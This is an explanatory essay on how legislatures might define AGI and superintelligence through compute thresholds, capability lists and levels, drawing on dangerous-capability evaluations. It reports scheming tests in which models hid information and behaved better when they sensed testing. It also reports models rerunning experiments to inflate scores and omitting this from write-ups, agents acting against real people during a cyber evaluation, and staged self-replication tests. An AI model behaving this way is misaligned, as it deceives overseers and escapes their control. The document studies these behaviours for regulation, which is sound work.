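# Capability lists and autonomy levels as legal definitions of artificial general intelligence

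## What a legal definition of advanced AI has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks; sources differ on how many tasks and which people. Superintelligence, in research usage, is AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every domain, though some bills use the word for systems at about human level. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Lawmakers have begun to write rules for all three, and those rules need definitions that let someone tell whether a given system is covered. Some drafters list dangerous abilities, such as deception or self-replication (when a system copies itself to other computers and runs there without human help). Others sort systems into levels by how well they perform compared with skilled people or by how much they do without human direction.

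### Contested words

*AGI*, a short brief from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists definitions of the term that have little in common. The earliest, from a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take over industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions use an economic result instead of ability, such as $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10%. Hendrycks, Bengio and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI*, chose the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as their standard. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*, they complained that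 the term had become a "constantly moving goalpost". These definitions would classify the same system differently, since a program could match a well-educated adult without ever earning anyone $100 billion, and a narrower program could earn that much first.

OpenAI's wording causes problems when read literally. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Wayne Law Review, points out that by 1901 machines had taken over most of the economically valuable activity of 1700, so by this test general AI arrived in the Victorian era. A plough is hardly autonomous, and Weitzel concedes that the point is arguable. Still, a court would need to know which year's work to measure "most" against, and the charter doesn't specify one.

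Some cognitive scientists doubt that there is anything to define. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, who denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in nature. Popular usage also changes. Weitzel describes an experiment in which participants read about either recent advances in AI or trees, then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI put more weight on the attributes that machines lack. This matters in court because judges in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, as Maas notes in *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary. If a statute used the term "AGI" without defining it, the range of systems it covered could change as the public got used to better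 machines.

The term "frontier model" avoids the comparison with people, but the standard it sets is meant to change as models improve. The Center for Data Innovation cites the European Union's AI Act, which defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models rather than by a set figure. Such a definition keeps up with the technology without amendment, but it could also let a developer drop out of the category merely because a competitor had released something better.

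### Studying, reporting and forbidding

When a legislature asks an agency to study AGI, the definition sets the scope of the report. A legislature may also impose duties on whoever builds a certain kind of model. California and New York, for example, require frontier developers to report incidents and to publish reports that include risk assessments, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. Or a legislature may use the definition to identify what nobody is allowed to build. In United States federal law, Congress also uses the definition to establish how far an agency's authority extends, and the agency then writes more exact definitions by regulation, as Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) set out in *Defining "Frontier AI"*.

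Take the wording "AI that matches or exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks". A commission told to study such systems can live with it. The commissioners pick a reading, include a few borderline cases, and the worst outcome is a chapter too many. In a reporting law the same words start to cost money. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, observe that companies facing an unclear rule may comply when they need not, or fail to comply without knowing it and incur a penalty. At least a doubtful company can file the report anyway. Under a criminal ban it has no such cheap precaution. Its engineers would have to know before training a model whether the result will be illegal, and the only safe course is not to train it. (American courts can also strike down a criminal statute that is too vague.)

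In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, the US Congress described artificial intelligence in five overlapping ways, one of which covers any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislative staff, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) judge that this breadth served the Department of Defense well enough for budgeting and coordination, because it allowed officials to track AI spending across a vast bureaucracy. Later drafters used the text as a template, and Adams, Bogen and colleagues call the result problematic where regulation needed more precision.

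A precisely worded ban can also fail. Maas gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s. Its drafters meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and they prohibited placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, endorse different inclusion criteria for different policies. Weitzel advises legislators to decide whether they would rather cover too many systems or too few. He would err toward a broad definition for autonomous weapons, where the great danger is that a developer designs a system to avoid the rule, and toward a narrow one for telemarketing. A criminal ban on superintelligence is hard to classify this way, because the harm from missing a system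 is a reason to define it broadly, but people who guess wrong about whether the ban covers their system would face criminal penalties, which is a reason to define it narrowly.

### Schuett's six tests

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019) uses European Union and United States law to draw up a list of requirements for legal definitions. He bases the rule against over-inclusion on the principle of proportionality, and the rule against under-inclusion on the need for regulation to work. He bases the requirements of precision and understandability on legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine. He treats practicability and flexibility only as good legislative practice.

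| Requirement | What the drafter must achieve | A definition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No over-inclusiveness | Leave out systems that need no regulation | "Machines that achieve goals in the world" covers a program that plays games |
| No under-inclusiveness | Take in every system that does need it | "Machines that achieve their goals" omits a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians |
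| Precision | Make it clear whether a particular case falls inside | "Tasks that require intelligence when people do them" depends on a disputed idea of human intelligence |
| Understandability | Stay close to ordinary language, so that non-experts can in principle apply it | "Cognitive architectures", in the defence act, is obscure outside the field and has no sharp boundary within it |
| Practicability | Allow a decision with little effort, on information people usually have | A Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation, would need a fresh run for every case |
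| Flexibility | Survive technical progress | A 1990s American export rule set "high-performance" computing at 195 million operations a second, and officials had to revise it six times in a decade |

Maas mentions a possible seventh test, which is that a developer should be able to tell before releasing or even building a model whether the definition will cover it. For a ban, this may be the most important requirement.

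The tests conflict because a precise number goes out of date quickly, while a phrase that lasts, such as "state of the art", is imprecise. Letting an agency set the number helps only somewhat. By Van Arsdale and Frazier's figures, a federal rule takes from six months to more than four years to issue, and the average at the Food and Drug Administration is three and a half years. Minor updates may go faster, and Congress can shorten the procedure.

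Schuett applied his list of criteria to existing definitions of AI and judged them over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise. He considered it debatable whether they were understandable and practicable, and found that they met only the flexibility criterion. He says these ratings are subjective.

### One hundred definitions

Weitzel's survey provides some figures on this complaint. He collected 100 laws, strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and hand-coded the elements of each definition. The survey covers AI in general, not AGI, but drafters of AGI laws are building on the same phrases.

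Thirty-two of the hundred documents contain no definition. Of the 68 that do, 54 refer to autonomy or decision-making, 46 to learning or adapting, 42 to generating some kind of output, and 36, still more than half, to imitating a human attribute, usually intelligence. A quarter of the jurisdictions use wording that, in Weitzel's reading, would classify a sundial or a dollar-store calculator as AI.

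Weitzel is especially critical of the European AI Act, whose definition is the most common one. It covers a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or content. He argues that Microsoft Word and the video game *Minecraft* both qualify, though a court might well read "infers" more strictly than he does. He also counts very different kinds of documents together. The Bletchley Declaration, a statement by governments at the 2023 AI safety summit, is not binding and does not need a definition, so the figure of 32 is less alarming than it looks. But some binding laws, including examples from China, also lack a definition, and in those laws the gap has consequences.

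### Why Schuett would not define general intelligence

If "AI" is a poor legal term, Schuett thinks "AGI" is no better, even though it picks out fewer systems. He considers three possible bases for a definition: technical approaches (how developers make a system), applications (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do). Nobody knows which technical approach will produce AGI, so a law tied to one method might miss a system built another way. Applications are little help because AGI is meant to have no particular application. That leaves capabilities, but the decisive one is generality, which he expects to remain "highly vague" in any definition.

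He proposes instead to define abilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". He argues that such abilities seem easier to define and would still capture the relevant risks. Such a rule also has the advantage of applying before AGI exists, when a regulator can still act.

The argument against a legal definition of generality is stronger than the argument for the replacement. A chess program that learns by playing against itself iteratively improves its own performance, but it does not need regulating. To exclude it, a drafter would have to specify what the system improves, by how much and with how little human help, all of which are matters of degree. Schuett's own ratings support this criticism. He finds that capabilities pass his tests of precision, understandability, practicability and flexibility but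 fail both tests of inclusion. An industrial robot and a vending machine can each manipulate physical objects, for example, but only the robot is dangerous. He rates capabilities as precise because many are yes-or-no matters, like having a robotic arm, but skill at deception or at helping someone make a weapon is a matter of degree. For regulation in general, he recommends combining elements of different kinds.

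### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest boundary is a compute threshold, a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. Rules in the United States have used 10^26 operations, and the European Union presumes systemic risk above 10^25. Developers can estimate the figure before training begins, so the threshold does well on precision and advance clarity. Its weakness, according to Bullock and colleagues, is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Weitzel gives two examples of the link between compute and capability weakening. OpenAI's o1 model gained much of its capability from computation performed after the user had asked a question, which a training threshold does not count. In late 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 outperformed several leading models at a stated training cost of about $5.5 million. Less than four months earlier, California's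 legislature had passed a bill that exempted models costing under $100 million.

A human-equivalence clause compares the system with people. This matches what most readers take AGI to mean and requires no forecast about technology. Weitzel objects that likeness to humans is a poor measure of power. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked by matching keywords, persuaded many users that it was intelligent, while a powerful system whose strengths are unlike those of humans could fall outside the definition. He is more favourable to using human ability as a minimum, since wording such as "at or above human level" at least covers superhuman systems.

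A capability list specifies the abilities that worry the legislature and doesn't try to define general intelligence. This ties the definition closely to the harm, but somebody has to test for each ability on the list.

A legal definition can use graded levels instead of a single threshold. This approach is modeled on the engineering standard SAE J3016, which sorts vehicles into six levels of driving automation. Schuett notes that policymakers in both the United States and the European Union have adopted the standard. Graded levels allow the law to impose light duties at the lower levels and heavy ones at the higher levels. They also make drafting harder, because each boundary between two levels is a separate definition that has to pass the same six tests.

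### "All of" and "any of"

Most statutes mix these elements, and their scope depends heavily on whether the items are joined by "and" or "or". Adding an item narrows the law if a system must meet all of them, and widens it if meeting any one is enough. California's current frontier law requires a "foundation model" to have broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks, and a "frontier model" must also meet a compute threshold. Under the defence act, a system needs to fit only one of five descriptions, so the vaguest description determines how broadly the definition applies.

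Bullock and colleagues trace the change within a single bill, California's vetoed SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered a model that had used more than 10^26 operations *or* could be expected to perform as well as one that had. The final version dropped the performance test and required more than 10^26 operations *and* a cost above $100 million. In the short term the cost condition excluded nothing, because that much computation cost more than $100 million anyway. Over time, the performance test would have let the law cover powerful models that needed less computation, while the cost condition would have kept it from covering many more developers as computing got cheaper.

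The choice between requiring any listed capability and requiring all of them is starker when the capabilities are dangerous. Suppose a ban names deception, self-replication and help with making weapons. If any one is enough, a program that bluffs at poker is arguably illegal. If the law requires all three, a system that can walk a novice through making a nerve agent is legal as long as it cannot copy itself, and a developer could avoid the ban by removing whichever capability is easiest to remove. Drafters who choose "any of" therefore need to word every entry carefully and state a degree of skill or harm, while those who choose "all of" need to be confident that the dangers will arrive together.

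Drafters can also nest the two or blur the distinction between them. The definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required several general features together with a serious risk to security, "such as by" one of three listed dangers. Because "such as" makes these dangers examples, a model could also meet the definition through a danger the order didn't list.

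## Dangerous capabilities and how they are measured

The capability list took roughly its present form in May 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) named nine abilities that developers should test for. Its 21 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and nonprofits, were worried about harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The nine abilities were hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-range planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge that it is a model, and of whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (escaping, earning money and running more AI systems). They left out abilities that help with almost everything, such as browsing the internet, and did not claim that the list was complete.

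Shevlane and colleagues wrote their list as a guide for testers, though they also wanted regulators to act on the results. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities together would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A statute that imposes a ban when a model has any single ability on the list is much stricter.

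In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement of "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Most of the subjects were the same, but the wording had changed.

| Subject | The 2023 list | The Beijing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | The model can break out of its environment, earn money, buy computing power and run other AI systems | No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help |
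| Deception | The model can construct believable lies, predict their effect and keep track of what to withhold | No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its ability or likelihood of crossing another red line |
| Weapons | The model can gain access to weapons or contribute to building new ones | No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction |
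| Hacking | The model can find and exploit flaws in computer systems and avoid detection | No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm |
| AI research | The model can build new AI systems or make existing ones more capable of harm | The line on self-improvement covers part of this |

The Beijing signatories dropped persuasion and planning and added power-seeking, which is a behavior rather than a capability. They also referred to outcomes and used words of degree, such as "substantially" and "serious". A tester can look for hacking skill in a sealed laboratory, but serious financial loss happens only outside it, so someone has to infer the risk of such loss from the skill.

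Companies had meanwhile begun to publish safety frameworks, policies that tie safety measures to tested capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued one in 2023. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that 16 companies agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable without mitigation. They could define those thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. In these frameworks, crossing a threshold usually obliges the company to add safeguards. If a legislator copied the wording of a threshold into a ban, a system that crossed it would be prohibited instead.

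### Why regulate by list

Supporters of capability lists argue that dangerous abilities may arrive before general intelligence does, that evaluators can test them one at a time, and that these abilities correspond to the harms legislators want to prevent.

The claim about timing looks much stronger now than it did in 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues could say only that training tends to give models abilities their developers neither intended nor foresaw. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) now provides a clear example, describing how two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help. Less than two weeks earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged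 none of the designs useful. A legal definition that required AI to match people at most cognitive tasks would arguably not yet apply to systems that can already break into such a network.

But some entries on the 2023 list are not narrow skills. The list describes long-range planning as working within and across many domains and carrying over to unfamiliar settings, which is most of what people mean by general intelligence. Shevlane and colleagues also note that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to cause mass harm, and they expect the riskiest cases to combine several abilities. If a catastrophe takes half a dozen strong skills, the first system to have them all might be close to AGI, but they argue that a system need not have them all because a user, hired workers or another AI system can supply what is missing. This argument applies better to a criminal who wants help with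 one step than to a system acting alone against its developers, which would have to obtain the missing abilities itself. They also expect models with greater overall ability to score higher on dangerous abilities. If so, a list may give a clearer trigger than a definition of AGI, but not a much earlier one.

Koessler and colleagues argue that evaluators can measure capabilities more easily than risk. But separate tests can miss dangerous combinations of capabilities, and evaluators cannot test for a route to disaster that nobody has thought of. A model's failure on a test is also weak evidence that it lacks the capability. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps greatly improved its performance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), finds that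 leading benchmarks often "saturate" within two years, meaning that the best models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. A federal rule can take longer than that to issue, so a benchmark named in a regulation might be useless by the time the regulation took effect.

Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. The AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. A law that requires such tests also has to set security requirements for them.

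A capability list matches the harm imperfectly because an ability is only one ingredient of a risk. Koessler and colleagues point to American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Such a rule directly limits the harm people fear. They consider this approach better in principle for AI as well, and recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds as a substitute only because present estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. The list also omits some harms a legislature might fear. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately excluded risks that arise from the wider economy or politics, such as mass unemployment, and risks from systems that are bad at important jobs, such as running a power grid.

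How much this matters depends on the entry, because the entries differ in kind and evaluators measure them in different ways.

### Self-replication

Companies routinely start and stop copies of a model to meet demand, and an agent (an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions) may launch helpers because its owner told it to. Self-replication becomes dangerous when the copies run on computers the developer doesn't control. Ordinary and dangerous copying differ in who authorised the copy and who can switch it off, so a definition that mentioned only copying would ban a good deal of cloud software.

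A complete test of self-replication would be unsafe, because a model that passed would be running outside human control. Evaluators therefore divide self-replication into stages and test each one in a closed environment. RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute released in 2025, has 20 groups of tasks covering four stages: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them elsewhere, and staying in operation. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. This fell to 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported a success rate on its self-replication tests of 5% for models from 2023 and 60% for the best models from 2025, but still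 thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

Those two statements are compatible. If a system has a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The true figure could be higher, since an agent can retry a failed step, or lower, since real cloud providers and banks have checks that a simulation leaves out. A drafter therefore has to decide whether a system "can self-replicate" if it passes every stage separately but has never completed the whole sequence. The 60% figure is also nearly a year old, and it is probably too low now because some of the stages involve getting past computer security and hacking advanced during 2026.

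### Deceiving overseers

The deception the Beijing signatories had in mind occurs when a system leads the people responsible for it to hold false beliefs about what it is doing or could do. They did not mean writing a convincing lie on request, playing a murderer in a detective story, keeping a surprise party secret or stating falsehoods by mistake, all of which any competent chatbot can do.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensity, meaning how readily it uses a capability to do harm. Evaluating deception requires testing both. A capability test gives the model a reason to deceive and measures whether its story stays consistent and whether a monitor catches it. A propensity test gives the model an ordinary task with an opportunity to hide something and counts how often it does so without anyone suggesting it.

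Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) ran the second kind of test on OpenAI models in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, using more than 180 artificial situations in which a model could withhold or distort relevant information. The model o3 did so 13% of the time. After training intended to discourage the behaviour, the rate fell to 0.4%, but the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and this recognition made them behave better. The rate also depends on which situations the researchers chose, so it is weak evidence of how often the same model would deceive someone during ordinary office work.

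An experiment that was not designed to test for deception shows how hard it can be to judge whether a model has been deceptive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the experiment, in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training AI. Both struggled, and both reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts contain reasoning that this would inflate the results. Anthropic's Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Owen and Bye do not decide whether the cause was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A court applying the word "deception" would have to decide, unless the statute defined the term by its effect on the reader, regardless of intention.

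Nearly every language model qualifies if the statute treats deception as an ability. If the statute instead treats it as a tendency, no finite number of tests can establish that a model lacks it, and a developer can change whether the model qualifies by training it further. Neither definition gives an engineer much guidance before a model exists.

### Weapons uplift

Uplift is the extra help that an AI system gives a person trying to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with other available tools. Measuring it requires comparing people who use the system with people who have only those other tools, so testing the model alone is not enough. A chatbot that explains how vaccines work teaches its user some biology, but it provides no uplift if a textbook would have served as well.

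Evaluators measure how much an AI system helps people with a dangerous task in much the same way that medical researchers test a drug. They recruit people of similar skill, give one group the AI system and the other only the internet, and set both the same harmless task as a substitute for the dangerous one. The measure is the difference between the two groups' results.

Results depend heavily on what the volunteers have to do. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices do the laboratory work itself. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without.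 These were only about four and five people, far too few to reveal a modest effect in either direction, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Together, the studies suggest that in 2025 AI helped beginners a great deal with planning and much less, if at all, with laboratory work. Newer models may help more with laboratory work.

The design also creates two problems for a legal definition. A trial with human volunteers takes months to run and publish, so a regulator who requires one will be judging a superseded model. The comparison group also keeps improving. If "other available tools" includes last year's freely downloadable AI, each new model may add only a little to what people already have, and every model could fall below the threshold even as the total help available grew large. A drafter can avoid the second problem by fixing the comparison, for instance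 to what a person could do with a search engine and no AI.

### Hacking, graded by difficulty

Harmful and harmless hacking require the same skill, so there is no useful way to define one as a capability without including the other. A security researcher looking for a flaw to repair does what a criminal does, up to the point of exploiting it. They differ in whether they have permission, which is not an ability a model can have. Developers and testers have therefore defined the hacking entry by level of skill.

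OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for two cases. In one, a model without human help finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and builds working attacks that exploit them. In the other, it devises and carries out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Whether a model meets this definition depends heavily on how "many" and "hardened" are interpreted, but the definition does identify the target, how well defended it is and how much help the attacker gets. Before releasing an Astra model in 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out the Critical level.

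Testers use similar scales. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* sorts challenges on real software and hardware into four grades and compares two OpenAI models:

| Grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and the newer model did better on Hard than on Medium. This may be chance, since the number of challenges was limited. Difficulty for people may also be a poor guide to difficulty for models, in which case a law that set its limit at "Hard" would not set it at the level of capability legislators intended. The Elite score of zero is the only result that leaves room for improvement.

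Cyber ranges test models in a simulated network, where they must carry an attack from first access to final goal. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute recorded the first complete success on a 32-step attack against a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Whether this success rate means that a model "can" compromise such a network is as much a legal question as a technical one, though it does for an attacker who can try again.

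The institute then built harder ranges. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, as a company network whose security design the builders had reviewed. They had planted no deliberate way through, so the models had to find one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Within eight months, the best result had gone from three successes in ten on an easy network to success in every completed run on a difficult one. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations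 to reassess their resilience now.

The conditions favoured the models in three ways. The institute had switched off their safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the models a head start. The AI Security Institute has said that its ranges generally lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. Switching off the safeguards is right for a capability list, which is meant to show what a model can do if someone steals it or gets round its restrictions, but it would be wrong for a rule about products on sale. If a statute used the phrase "capable of" without specifying whether the safeguards were on or off, a developer and a prosecutor could test the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

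### Automating AI research

Legislators worry about automated AI research because it could speed up the development of all the other capabilities. In its fullest form, AI systems choose research questions, devise methods, run the experiments and produce better AI systems, with little or no human work. Harmless related tools include coding assistants that complete a line for an engineer and programs that try a thousand settings and keep the best, both of which have been part of AI research for years. There is a continuous range between these tools and full automation, and researchers disagree about how far along it AI has progressed, partly because they measure different things.

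One approach is to leave an AI system alone with a research problem. In an experiment that Owen and Bye summarise, Epoch AI chose a training technique that human researchers had recently published and that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen. It gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, without internet access, and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. Success meant matching the human researchers' gain. Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of the human gain on a generous reading, but its method also slowed training down, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. It seemed to have copied earlier methods.

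The training data of two newer models probably included the human technique, but neither matched it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, partly reconstructing the technique without crediting its source. This suggests that models have difficulty both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. This is only one research problem, though, and a model might do better on another.

METR's November update covers shorter and more varied tasks. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that these people have about five years' relevant experience on average, and compares their situation to that of a new employee who doesn't know the project. On the original set of tasks, the length of task that leading models could manage doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model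 capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the useless AI-designed evaluations turned up on these. By Newsroom America's account, models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments; they are strongest on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

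A second approach measures how much AI speeds up a laboratory's research, rather than what AI can do alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are now advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

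Fifteen per cent of one human invention is compatible with a doubling of a whole company's pace. Suppose research consists of steps done in sequence, and AI reduces the time for a fraction *p* of the work to nothing while people do the rest at their old speed. The whole then goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, so the pace doubles when *p* is one half. AI could therefore double the pace by writing the code and running the experiments, even if every original idea still came from people. Progress also depends on computing power, which this calculation leaves out. Sarma and colleagues suggest an official reassessment once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research, which on these simple assumptions happens to be the point at which the pace doubles.

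Anthropic's own policy already uses such a doubling as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is automation rather than more computing power or some other input. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

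METR's interval runs from well below two to well above it, so its estimate can't establish whether the threshold has been reached. That uncertainty may be tolerable for a company deciding how careful to be, but a prosecutor would need to prove both the figure and its cause. Such a threshold also describes an organisation more than a model, since the same model would not produce a doubling at a firm with few researchers and little computing power. The organisation also holds the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material from METR's published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

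## Capability lists in bills, laws and executive orders

In October 2023, five months after Shevlane and colleagues published their list of nine dangerous abilities, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used three capabilities to help define a "dual-use foundation model". Any company developing such a model, or planning to, had to tell the government about its training runs, its security and the results of its safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but congressional drafters have kept some of its wording and attached heavier consequences to it.

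### The dual-use foundation model

The order's definition starts with four general features. The model has broad training data, mostly learns without human labelling, contains at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health and safety. The order gives three examples of how a model might do so:

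- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws across a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

Each example ties the ability to a harmful use. A program that bluffs at poker deceives people, but not to escape anyone's control, so the deception example does not cover it. The weapons example is close to what uplift trials measure, but it mentions only non-experts. A model that helped only trained virologists could be covered only because the words "such as" leave the list open to other examples.

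A model met the definition if it showed these abilities or "could be easily modified to exhibit" them. Without that phrase, a developer could have avoided the definition by training a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing its weights, even though anyone who downloaded it could train the refusals away. Under the order, safeguards offered to users also made no difference to whether a model qualified. This settles whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off, which a definition that only uses the words "capable of" leaves open.

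The order did not specify who had to be able to modify the model "easily", or at what cost. A laboratory that holds the weights and owns a data centre can easily make changes that are impossible for a customer with a subscription. The order also did not explain what counts as a modification. A new prompt, a set of software tools and a month of further training all change what a model can do. Under this wording, a model could become a dual-use foundation model as soon as somebody published a clever prompt, like the one that improved GPT-3, and its developer might not find out until later.

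The list of three capabilities reflected the government's concerns but had little practical effect. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, the duty to report applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order, so these thresholds determined who had to report for as long as the order was in force.

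### Superintelligence as something to study

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), in September of that year. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", all of three characteristics:

| Characteristic | What the AI can enable a device or program to do |
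|---|---|
| Long autonomous operation | Work autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives |
| Human-level performance | Match or exceed people's cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour |
| Escape through self-modification | Potentially show the capacity to change or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly get round human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity" |

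This definition of superintelligence sets the capability threshold at matching people, so it is a definition of AGI with two further conditions. A system must meet all three, which excludes a highly capable model that answers one question at a time and then stops, as well as a warehouse robot that runs for months but can only move boxes.

The wording on self-modification is much looser than this structure suggests. The AI need only be able to *enable* software to *potentially* exhibit a *capacity* that *could plausibly* defeat human control, and an AI that can't yet do this still counts if someone could easily modify it so that it can. An agent that can edit the file of instructions it starts from arguably qualifies. The closing words about unprecedented risks can be read as an extra condition that somebody has to prove or as the drafters' comment on what such an ability implies. The bill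 also doesn't define "long stretches of time", which could mean an afternoon or a year.

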